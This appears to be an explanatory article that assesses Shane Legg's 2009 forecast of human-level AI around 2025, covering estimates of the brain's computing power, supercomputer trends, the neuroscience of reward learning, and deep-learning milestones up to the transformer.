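# Forecasting human-level AI: the 2025 prediction, and why missing algorithms rather than hardware made the date uncertain

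## What was the forecast of human-level AI around 2025?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, unlike a chess program or a speech recogniser, which does only one job. Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, and have disagreed even more about when it would arrive. In December 2009 Shane Legg, a researcher at University College London, published an unusually specific numerical forecast that gave about 2025 as the most likely date. He argued that computing power was no longer the obstacle and that the date depended on finding the right algorithms. The next year he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind.

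The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel.

In 2009 Legg wrote only of "roughly human level AGI", and in 2011 he conceded that "human level" was a rather vague term, since a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. His later definitions are more precise. In October 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, how to recognise AGI, and Legg described a test in two stages. The machine first has to match human performance on a very broad suite of cognitive tests. Then people look for any task that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they find none after real effort, the machine is AGI for all practical purposes. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Genewein, Franklin and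 colleagues (2026) that Legg co-wrote, defines AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that meets this definition to be superhuman at many of those tasks already. Neither definition requires the abilities of the best physicist or composer, which would presumably take longer.

### Mode, median, mean and interval

A forecast of a date is a spread of probability over many dates, which a few standard numbers can summarise. Suppose an engineer has to estimate how long a tunnel will take to dig, and she writes down twenty cases that she thinks are equally likely. The work ends in year 2 in one case, year 3 in six, year 4 in four, year 5 in three, year 6 in two, year 7 in two, year 10 in one and year 13 in one.

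The mode, or most likely date, is year 3 here. The median, the date with a 50% chance on either side, is year 4. The mean, the probability-weighted average of the dates, is year 5. A 90% interval leaves out 5% of the cases at each end, here one case each, so it runs from year 3 to year 10.

If the worst case took 33 years instead of 13, the mean would rise to year 6, but the mode and median would not change. Forecasts of unsolved research problems tend to have this lopsided shape because there is a limit to how early an answer can come but hardly any limit to how late. One standard curve with this shape is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It has a long right tail, and its mode, median and mean always fall in that order.

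### The dates Legg gave

Legg's forecast began when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer. He told TIME that the conclusion he drew from the book sent him back to university. He started a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003 and wrote his thesis on superintelligent machines. His accounts of when he made the prediction differ slightly. In blog posts from 2009 and 2010 he traced it back to about 1999, but he told Patel that he formed these beliefs "around 2001". Either way, the prediction is much older than the neuroscience he cited for it in 2009, and that evidence did not change the date.

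In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg told Jonathan Despres that he expected a boom in AI around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress, possibly after a market correction. He expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s. The interview is undated, but its wording suggests it took place before 2010.

Legg (2009) gave the full set of numbers on 7 December 2009 in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the annual review of predictions on his blog. He kept 2025 as his mode, but when he tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically, he found that his mean was 2028. He explained that he had not become more pessimistic, and that the probability he assigned to the years between 2030 and 2040 had raised the mean. His 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036. He did not publish his working, so readers could not check how he had reached these numbers.

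At the end of 2010 he repeated the forecast, specifying a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. On 31 December 2011 he left it unchanged, "under the assumption that nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". He also added a prediction of an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, with little of it programmed in, and that could solve simple problems it had not met before.

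The proviso about war makes the forecast conditional. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that a catastrophe stops the work first has to reduce Legg's probability for any given date by about a tenth.

In Legg's log-normal distribution, 2025 was the mode, and more than half of the probability lay after it. By his own numbers, AGI was therefore more likely to arrive after 2025 than before it. Retellings have confused the figures. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, for instance, traced 50-50 odds for 2028 to his 2011 blog, where 2028 was the mean. Legg did give even odds for 2028 in a separate 2011 interview, and he has stood by them since, to Patel in 2023 and later for what he now calls "minimal AGI", as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

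Few AI researchers took the prediction seriously at the time. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, both thought it was "pretty crazy" until they changed their minds in 2023. Outside the universities, Tim Tyler made a similar forecast. His talk *How long before superintelligence?*, with an estimate from October 2008, included a roughly bell-shaped curve that also peaked around 2025. The curve was for superintelligence, meaning a machine vastly smarter than people in most domains, but Tyler expected that to follow soon after human-level AI.

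The sharpest criticism came from Carl Shulman, who writes on the future of AI, in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He questioned the width of Legg's interval, doubting that other people who knew as much about AI and neuroscience would give similar dates. If they would not, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could put 90% on an eighteen-year window. Legg answered that hardly anyone followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing all at once. The few such people he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, he said, though he granted that they were quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then offered a counterexample, the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he thought cognitive science was unlikely to be much help in building AGI.

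Shulman's argument was stronger. People who choose to study all three subjects are more likely than most to expect AGI soon, so their agreement is weak evidence. Setting aside a whole discipline's doubts because its methods look unpromising could also be a mistake, which is a reason for a wider interval.

In the same post, Legg also predicted, half-jokingly, that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had arrived when it did. He had told Despres much the same. This makes the main forecast harder to score, because widespread denial in 2025 would be expected both if AGI had not arrived and if it had but the sceptics were stubborn. Only a definition of the threshold can distinguish the two cases, and Legg had not attached one to the forecast in 2009.

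### The argument behind the date

Legg gave an early version of the argument in a talk in London on 31 October 2009. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reported the talk's last slide, which assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop (a million billion operations per second), researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like systems, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktops, with unpredictable results. The nightmare in the title was that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe.

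AI at the time was a long way from this. One of the general learning programs in the talk could learn to play noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple Pac-Man without being programmed with good strategies, and its developers were starting to teach it draughts.

The December post, five weeks later, made a simpler argument. Computers will be fast enough, and the brain shows that a workable design exists, so the open question is when researchers will find the remaining algorithms.

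Legg extrapolated fifty years of supercomputer speeds and concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore". He still thought faster machines would help, because researchers could use them to search for algorithms more effectively and to run inefficient algorithms that slower machines could not. Tyler reported that most researchers in the field agreed that hardware was not the limiting factor, and he treated estimates of the brain's computing power as giving only the earliest possible date for human-level AI.

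Legg treated the brain as evidence that AGI can be built and as a rough guide to what a working design contains. At a high level, he wrote, neuroscience was revealing "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He pointed to layered processing for perception and action, a more precisely timed control of movement, and beneath these a system for reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward. In the comments, he said people had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He argued that the discovery that the brain relies on it is a good hint that it can be part of a working design, and that each such hint greatly reduces the number of designs engineers have left to search.

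One commenter was unpersuaded because he had read a fair number of neuroscience papers over the previous year and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI, apart from some work on the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory). There also seemed to be no timeline for when things would become clearer. This is a fair objection to using neuroscience to predict when AGI will arrive, since knowing that the brain learns from reward is not enough to build a machine that does it well. Tyler thought that fully reverse-engineering the brain might take until the second half of the century, but he expected machine intelligence long before that, by other routes.

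Legg partly agreed. He was confident about reinforcement learning. There were still three candidate accounts of how the brain does it, but he expected the picture to clear up "in the next year or so". He called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack", and doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be of much use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would, by itself, produce methods good enough to fill the cortex's role some time in the next ten years. Legg did not spell out the arithmetic, but this would have solved the hardest part by about 2019 and left some six years for everything else. He told a commenter who had a plan for AGI that there were still "some serious mountains to be climbed" in the details of some key parts.

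Legg's 2009 post gives little reason to expect the algorithms to arrive on time, beyond the state of the research. He gave a more general reason to Patel in 2023, when he reconstructed his thinking from around 2001. He expected computing power and the quantity of data to grow exponentially for decades. This growth would make algorithms that could exploit both more valuable, so more people would look for them, and each success would make the computers and data more valuable in turn. He supposed that big things would start to happen in the 2020s, when it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. This is a good reason to expect people to search hard for the algorithms, but a much weaker basis for predicting how long the search will take. It also deserves less weight than the 2009 post because he recounted it two decades after the fact, when large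 language models were already in use.

The date therefore depends on how long each missing algorithm takes to find. Suppose that one necessary algorithm is still missing in 2015. If such problems take two years to solve, it will be found in 2017, and if they take ten, in 2025. With three missing algorithms that must be found in sequence, the dates become 2021 and 2045. Tyler argued in *The number of insights before superintelligence* that the number of insights still needed affects both the date and how uncertain it is. He noted that if a single theoretical breakthrough would be enough, it might come at almost any time.

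## Was computing power the obstacle?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the same claim as Legg in the early 1970s. He wrote that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec disagreed, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). AI researchers' computers at the time performed about a million operations per second, which Moravec found hopelessly slow even for simple stereo vision. Estimates of the brain's speed now start about ten million times higher, so McCarthy was probably wrong about the hardware. Legg could point to much faster machines in 2009, but he did not say in his post how fast a human-level machine would need to be.

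### Estimates of the brain's speed

Earlier forecasters estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, then projected the growth of computer speeds to find when a machine would match it. The usual unit is FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. Some older authors counted instructions instead, which is close enough for estimates this rough.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100). The brain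 is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would make the estimate consistent with Deep Blue's speed. The check is weak because he had no independent evidence for the figure of one thirtieth.

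Other forecasters estimated the brain's computing power by counting the signals between neurons. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as an upper bound and Moravec's figure as a lower bound. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

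The estimates differ a thousandfold mainly because they measure different things. Researchers who count signals assume that a machine has to reproduce every one of them. Moravec assumed an efficient program that copies what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together. When the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg counted signals and got 10^16, Moravec replied that only the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". But Moravec's own estimate had risen from 10^12 in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s, and it reached 10^14 only when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

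Projecting the growth in computer speed was the easier step. Bostrom started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. Reaching 10^14 operations per second would take about six doublings, and reaching 10^17 would take about sixteen.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | When supercomputers would match it | When they did |
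|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | by about 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | by 2010 | 2013 |

These dates held up well, but Kurzweil's forecast for cheap computers was too optimistic. He expected a computer as fast as the brain to cost $1,000 in about 2023. In 2020, a graphics chip with 10^14 FLOPS cost about $10,000. That is 10^13 FLOPS per $1,000, two thousand times less than he expected for 2023.

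None of the three thought that hardware was enough, and although they had calculations for the hardware, they could only guess about the software. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and in his 2005 book he described the software as even more critical. He expected both by the end of the 2020s because he thought knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out, he never measured that growth in years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so his argument cannot show that the software would be ready in time. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn the brain's basic principles. He also allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to computers as fast as the best supercomputers. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

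### Legg's supercomputer projections

Legg used his chart of supercomputer speeds in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* to predict about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat after 2020.

The 2020 prediction was nearly right. The fastest computer that year, Fugaku in Japan, reached 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second, a little under half of the predicted 10^18, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. The error is small for a decade in which speeds rose more than two hundredfold.

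The 2030 prediction looks unlikely to come true. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) put the fastest machine in November 2026 at 2.198 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second. To reach 10^20 by the end of 2029, the record would have to rise about 45-fold in three years, after rising only fivefold in the previous six. Of the 500 machines on the list, 27 were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history.

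In 2024 the company xAI assembled 100,000 H100 chips, each of which Nvidia rates at about 10^15 operations per second for AI work. Their combined rating reached 10^20 six years before Legg's deadline, but for a different kind of operation from the one he plotted.

His chart showed scores on LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves an enormous system of linear equations. The list uses a version that measures the speed a machine keeps up for the whole calculation while storing each number in 64 bits. Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, calls this sustained double-precision performance. Neural networks tolerate much cruder rounding, so AI chips use numbers of 16 bits or fewer and do many more operations per second. Chip makers also quote the theoretical peak speed, which real programs do not reach.

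LineShine's score varies widely with the test. According to TOP500 (2026), which publishes the ranking, it scored 2.198 × 10^18 on LINPACK, against a theoretical peak of 2.74 × 10^18. It scored 7.92 × 10^18 on a test that allows lower precision, but only 2.2 × 10^16 on one that depends more on moving data. Legg's forecast should be scored on LINPACK, the measure he used, and it will very probably fail on that test. The low-precision score is more relevant to whether hardware held AI back, and by that measure growth was faster than he predicted.

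### How far the brain estimate could move the date

Legg could dismiss hardware as an obstacle only if uncertainty about the brain's speed made little difference to the date. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the research funder Open Philanthropy, provides a later and more careful estimate against which to test this. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, giving most weight to estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. On that basis he found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. He also warned that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low figures.

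The fastest computer passed 10^13 FLOPS in 2002 and 10^17 in 2018, a tenfold increase about every four years. Growth was slightly faster in the data available to Legg in 2009. By Bostrom's figures, the record rose from 1.5 × 10^12 FLOPS in December 1997 to 2.6 × 10^14 in October 2005, or tenfold about every three and a half years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the predicted date by about three and a half years, and an error as large as Carlsmith's whole range, a factor of 10,000, would move it by about fourteen.

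Most of those fourteen years had already passed. The fastest computer in late 2009 ran at just under 2 × 10^15 FLOPS. At the growth rate of the time, the record would reach 10^17 around the start of 2016, two years before Legg's 90% interval began. Legg noted that a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already reach about 10^13 on the matrix calculations that neural networks use. So for any figure in this range, he had good grounds to think that hardware would not prevent a human-level system from running, given the right algorithm.

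The uncertainty above the range is harder to dismiss. If the brain's equivalent were 10^21, the hardware would arrive in about 2030 at the same growth rate, after his most likely date. Growth has since slowed, and a tenfold gain on LINPACK now takes eight or nine years, so an error in the estimate shifts the date further than it did. The blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) gave a much wider range of dates. It used estimates from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOPS and assumed that buyers would wait until a human-level system cost no more than $1 million an hour to run. Under those assumptions, affordable hardware could have arrived before 2007 or could arrive as late as 2063.

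The hardware also needs enough memory, as well as speed. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would be adequate.

### Running a system and training it

A more serious problem is that all these figures describe the computing needed to run a finished system. Training one takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

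Moravec had expected something similar. He imagined that supercomputers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, would do the learning once, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every robot. But most forecasts based on the brain compared the computing power of the fastest computer with the amount needed to run a mind.

Suppose a machine learns as efficiently as a person does from birth to about age thirty, which is roughly a billion seconds. If it runs at 10^15 FLOPS, training takes 10^15 × 10^9, or 10^24, operations. The fastest computer of 2009 would have needed about sixteen years for this. A developer who wants to finish in 10^7 seconds, about four months, needs a computer a hundred times as fast as the one that will run the finished system.

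This raises Carlsmith's range by a factor of 100, to between 10^15 and 10^19 FLOPS. The fastest computer passed 10^15 in 2008, so if the low end is correct, Legg was right even about training. But at the growth rate of the time, the fastest computer would not reach 10^19 until about 2023, which is well inside his interval and two years before his most likely date. No machine has yet reached 10^19 on LINPACK, although clusters of AI chips have passed it at low precision.

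The assumption about learning also favors Legg's prediction, because nobody in 2009 had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a child. Developers also rarely succeed on the first training run. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* compares the work to raising a child many times over before finding a good enough starting point. If evolution counts as part of the brain's training, that training required far more computing still. Such considerations led Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra to base her later forecast, Biological Anchors, on the computing needed for training.

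Judging by what he told Patel in 2023, Legg also had training in mind, but his 2009 post did not mention it. That omission made the post's conclusion about computing power too strong.

### Faster computers as a way to find algorithms

Even if the hardware of 2009 had been enough to train a human-level system, more of it would have helped, because researchers find algorithms partly by trying things out. Legg acknowledged this in 2009. It blurs his distinction between hardware and algorithms, since an algorithm can be missing because researchers lacked the computing power to find it.

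Geoffrey Hinton gave four reasons why neural networks took so long to succeed: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the networks' starting values badly, and they used the wrong function inside each artificial neuron. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* argues that the last reason is also evidence that hardware mattered, because theory had steered researchers away from the better function and its success was still hard to explain afterwards. Faster computers let researchers run more experiments, which are a good way to make such discoveries. But Hinton was looking back over decades, so his list does not show that the computers of 2009 were still too slow.

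Moravec had relied on the same link between speed and discovery. He pointed out that AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, and that programs for reading text and recognising speech improved once the machines got faster. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processing speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and Hanson argued that Moravec had given no reason to expect faster machines to help with those.

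Hanson also asked whether Moravec's logic meant that a funder should dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which the price of computing power halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get computers fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten of them and spends all the money on their machines, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error by then, since "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model did not specify how many trials were needed or what resources each would take. Legg's forecast also lacked these numbers. Without them, nobody could say how much sooner a faster computer would produce the missing algorithms.

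In a 2010 online discussion of Legg's predicted date, one participant argued that enough hardware makes any software problem easy. This participant suggested that researchers could join up models of the brain's circuits, put them in a simulated game world with ever harder puzzles, and let an evolutionary search keep the best. A second participant called this naive, because cryptographers can easily create problems that take enormous amounts of hardware to solve. The second participant thought a better reason for optimism was that the brain already exists and engineers could copy it if all else failed. The first agreed, but thought that copying a brain without understanding it was a long way off.

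The objection from cryptography shows that "any" is too strong, but it does not settle the case of AI. Cryptographers design their problems to resist search, whereas evolution did find intelligence by trial and error. The difficulty is how much computation it would take to repeat that search. Moravec estimated that evolution had needed at most about 10^18 survival experiments, each the life of one animal. Suppose it needed that many, and every animal was a housefly, which he rated at 10^8 instructions per second, and lived for about ten days, or 10^6 seconds. Repeating the search would then take 10^32 operations, which LineShine would need more than a million years to perform. No plausible growth in hardware before 2025 could have made that feasible, so researchers needed good ideas about where to look.

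## Which algorithms were missing in 2009, and what filled the gaps?

Legg looked to the brain for those ideas. He saw two large parts in its design that an engineer would have to copy or replace: a system that learns from reward, and the cortex, which turns raw sensation into an understanding of what is going on.

### Learning from reward

A learner that meets rewards only now and then has to work out which of its earlier choices earned them. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, solves this by comparing each prediction with the one that follows it. The learner keeps a value V(s) for every situation s, which is the total reward it expects from there on, with later rewards counting for less. When it moves from s to the next situation, s′, and collects a reward r on the way, it makes this update:

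V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. The learning rate a sets how far the value moves. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the learner's earlier estimate and the estimate its latest experience supports.

Suppose a mouse in a maze gives a corridor the value 2 and the room at its end the value 6, because it has found food in the room before. The mouse walks down the corridor, finds nothing on the way and enters the room. With g = 0.9 and a = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, so the corridor's value rises by a tenth of that, to 2.34, even though the mouse has eaten nothing. If the room keeps its value, the corridor's value climbs towards 5.4 over many walks, and the places that lead to the corridor then gain value too. *Computational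 reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* explains that the learner never has to look more than one step ahead.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan (Legg's supervisor in London by 2009) and Read Montague reported a signal very like this error in monkeys, in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected, did not react when it was fully expected, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share of recorded dopamine neurons that behaved this way at 55 to 80%. The formula gives the same pattern. If the reward at the end of a trial is worth 1, the error is 1 when the monkey expected nothing and got the reward, 0 when it expected the reward and got it, and −1 when it expected the reward and got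 nothing.

Computer scientists, rather than neuroscientists, developed this algorithm. They were inspired by psychologists' models of animal learning, and by the late 1990s they had used it to train programs that played backgammon and chess at master level. Neuroscientists then recognised it in the brain. Their finding gave Legg a good reason to include reinforcement learning in his design, but he already had a working method.

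Legg was too optimistic about the biology. Leading researchers told him they already had a pretty good idea of how the brain learns from reward and would understand it within ten years. He expected them to find out even sooner which of three reinforcement learning algorithms the brain uses. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, and an actor-critic system learns values and choices of action separately.

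Some later evidence strengthened the TD account. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, described a multistep task in which monkeys' dopamine neurons tracked the difference between the sum of future rewards and the monkeys' prediction of it. In the same year, Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the signal causes learning. An animal that already expects food after one cue normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because the food doesn't surprise it. When the experimenters stimulated rats' dopamine neurons as the food arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

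Other findings fit the TD account poorly. Dopamine release ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently. Theorists have modified the TD account to explain these results. The finding that dopamine supports learning even without a reward is harder to explain, because the formula includes only values and rewards. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving toward a new paradigm, either by greatly improving the TD account or by abandoning it.

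Until recently, it was unclear how the brain was wired to carry out temporal difference (TD) learning. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to drive a group of neurons in mice that carry a signal resembling V(s). They tried seven patterns of stimulation and measured the dopamine that followed. Dopamine jumped when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended, as the formula predicts for a value that rises and falls. They also estimated the mice's discount factor at about 0.53 per second, so a reward loses nearly half its value if it comes a second later. This strongly supports a TD computation in one circuit, but it came almost sixteen years after Legg's post. The delay had little effect on his forecast, because engineers could use TD learning without knowing how a mouse's neurons compute it.

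### A stand-in for the cortex

Legg expected machine learning to produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years, in the form of some kind of "hierarchical temporal generative model". A generative model learns what its data look like well enough to produce new examples. A temporal one does this for sequences, so it can predict what comes next. In a hierarchical one, each layer describes the layer below it in more abstract terms. If the model were given a film of a bouncing ball, the bottom layer might register edges, the next layer a round shape, and the top layer a ball that is falling and about to hit the floor. The model could then generate the next few frames from that description.

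Legg named four lines of research that might lead to such a model, and ended the list with "etc." Temporal graphical models use probabilities to link hidden causes from one moment to the next. Liquid computation feeds a signal into a fixed, randomly connected network and trains only the part that reads the network's activity. Slow feature analysis extracts properties that change slowly, such as which object is in view, from inputs that change quickly, such as individual pixels. Deep belief networks were first on his list, and he mentioned them most.

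Hinton (2009), in *Deep belief networks*, describes these networks as a stack of simple modules called restricted Boltzmann machines. Each has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which learn to detect patterns in it. Units in the same layer have no connections to one another, and this makes training fast. Hinton went through the procedure in his lecture for the 2024 physics prize, *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*:

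1. Put an image on the visible units and let it switch hidden units on or off.
2. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the image, and then update the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Strengthen each connection if its two units are on together more often with real images than with reconstructions, and weaken it if less often.

If a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for 60 of 100 real images and 40 of 100 reconstructions, the connection between them strengthens in proportion to the difference, 0.2. When the module has learned enough, its hidden activity becomes the training data for a second module, whose hidden activity trains a third.

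The mathematics shows why stacking helps. The first module, with connection strengths W, assigns a probability to a piece of data v by adding up over all hidden patterns h:

p(v) = Σ p(h|W) p(v|h,W)

p(h|W) is the probability that the module assigns to each hidden pattern h, and p(v|h,W) is the probability that h produces v. A second module keeps p(v|h,W) but replaces p(h|W) with a better model of which hidden patterns actually occur. Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh proved in 2006 that adding a module this way, if done correctly, raises a lower bound on the probability that the whole stack assigns to its training data.

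This training appealed to researchers in 2009 because it works without labels, and unlabelled data is plentiful. It also gave them a way to train deep networks, which most of them believed was too hard. They could first let a stack of layers learn the structure of images or sounds, then add a final layer for the task and adjust the whole network with backpropagation, the standard method of tracing an error back through the layers. Researchers had already tried such networks on video and recordings of human movement, so work on the "temporal" part had begun.

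The network that Hinton (2005) built to generate handwritten digits had only 1.7 million connections, though. He estimated that the human visual system has thousands of billions of parameters, around a million times as many. Legg was betting that this family of methods, or something like it, would scale up by many orders of magnitude in ten years.

### The assumptions of the Halloween scenario

Legg had made similar assumptions in his "Halloween scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood, who reported the talk, found the one about petaflop desktops the least contentious.

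The forecast was too optimistic by the measure Legg was using for desktops that year, 32-bit matrix arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top desktop graphics card from 2022, does about 8 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, a twelfth of a petaflop. At 8-bit precision, which is enough to run many neural networks, it comes within a factor of two of a petaflop.

The assumption that neuroscientists would understand reward learning fairly well was about half right, as the dopamine research shows. Wood worded the assumption about powerful learning algorithms oddly, as researchers finding algorithms that "explain and replicate deep belief networks". Researchers understood these networks well by the early 2020s, but they had stopped using them about a decade earlier.

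### The main steps, 2012 to 2024

Deep belief networks had one big success first. In 2009, two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that networks trained this way recognised fragments of speech better than existing methods, and by 2012 Google was using the approach on Android phones. Researchers then found simpler ways to set a network's starting values. Hinton compares restricted Boltzmann machines to enzymes because they helped the field move from believing that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and were no longer needed after that.

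In 2012, an image-recognition network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won over the rest of the field by almost halving the error rate in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, Yann LeCun and Hinton credit the million or so labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected, and Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics chips. They describe the network as basically the kind LeCun had been developing for many years, a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image. A simpler function inside each artificial neuron made the network easy to train without the layer-by-layer stage.

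The 2012 network performed one part of the cortex's role, hierarchical visual processing, using a method Legg had not listed. It did not generate anything or model time. Neuroscience contributed through studies of the visual cortex in the 1950s and 1960s, which inspired the convolutional design.

**Atari play** (2013 to 2015) was much closer to Legg's plan. In December 2013 DeepMind showed a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. A 2015 *Nature* paper, which Legg co-wrote, extended this to 49 games, and in 29 of them the program got more than three quarters of a professional tester's score. The program combined a convolutional network with Q-learning, one of the three variants Legg had mentioned. The network estimated the future score for each joystick move, and the TD error determined how its connections changed. The program also stored past moments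 of play and learned from them again in random order. The DeepMind team called this biologically inspired, although Long-Ji Lin had used it for reinforcement learning in the early 1990s.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a forum essay, went too far in taking results like these as proof that a simple architecture with a general learning rule is a path to AGI. Legg had said in 2011 that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. The Atari program met the first condition, but DeepMind had to train a new network for every game.

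In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, a network design for translating text. Its main operation, attention, determines which parts of the input the network combines. Each word produces a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The network compares one word's query with the keys of the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. In "the boat reached the bank", "bank" might give "boat" a weight of 0.7 and split the rest among the other words. The average then mostly carries information about boats, so the next layer can treat "bank" as the side of a river. Because the network does this for all the words at once, it runs efficiently on graphics chips, which made it practical to train far larger models.

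The transformer came from machine translation and drew little on neuroscience or Legg's list. AIhub's *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards* (2024) says that the transformer differs from Boltzmann machines, "or so it seemed initially". In 2020, researchers showed that attention matches the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a relative of the Boltzmann machine. But that was three years after the transformer appeared, so the match is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

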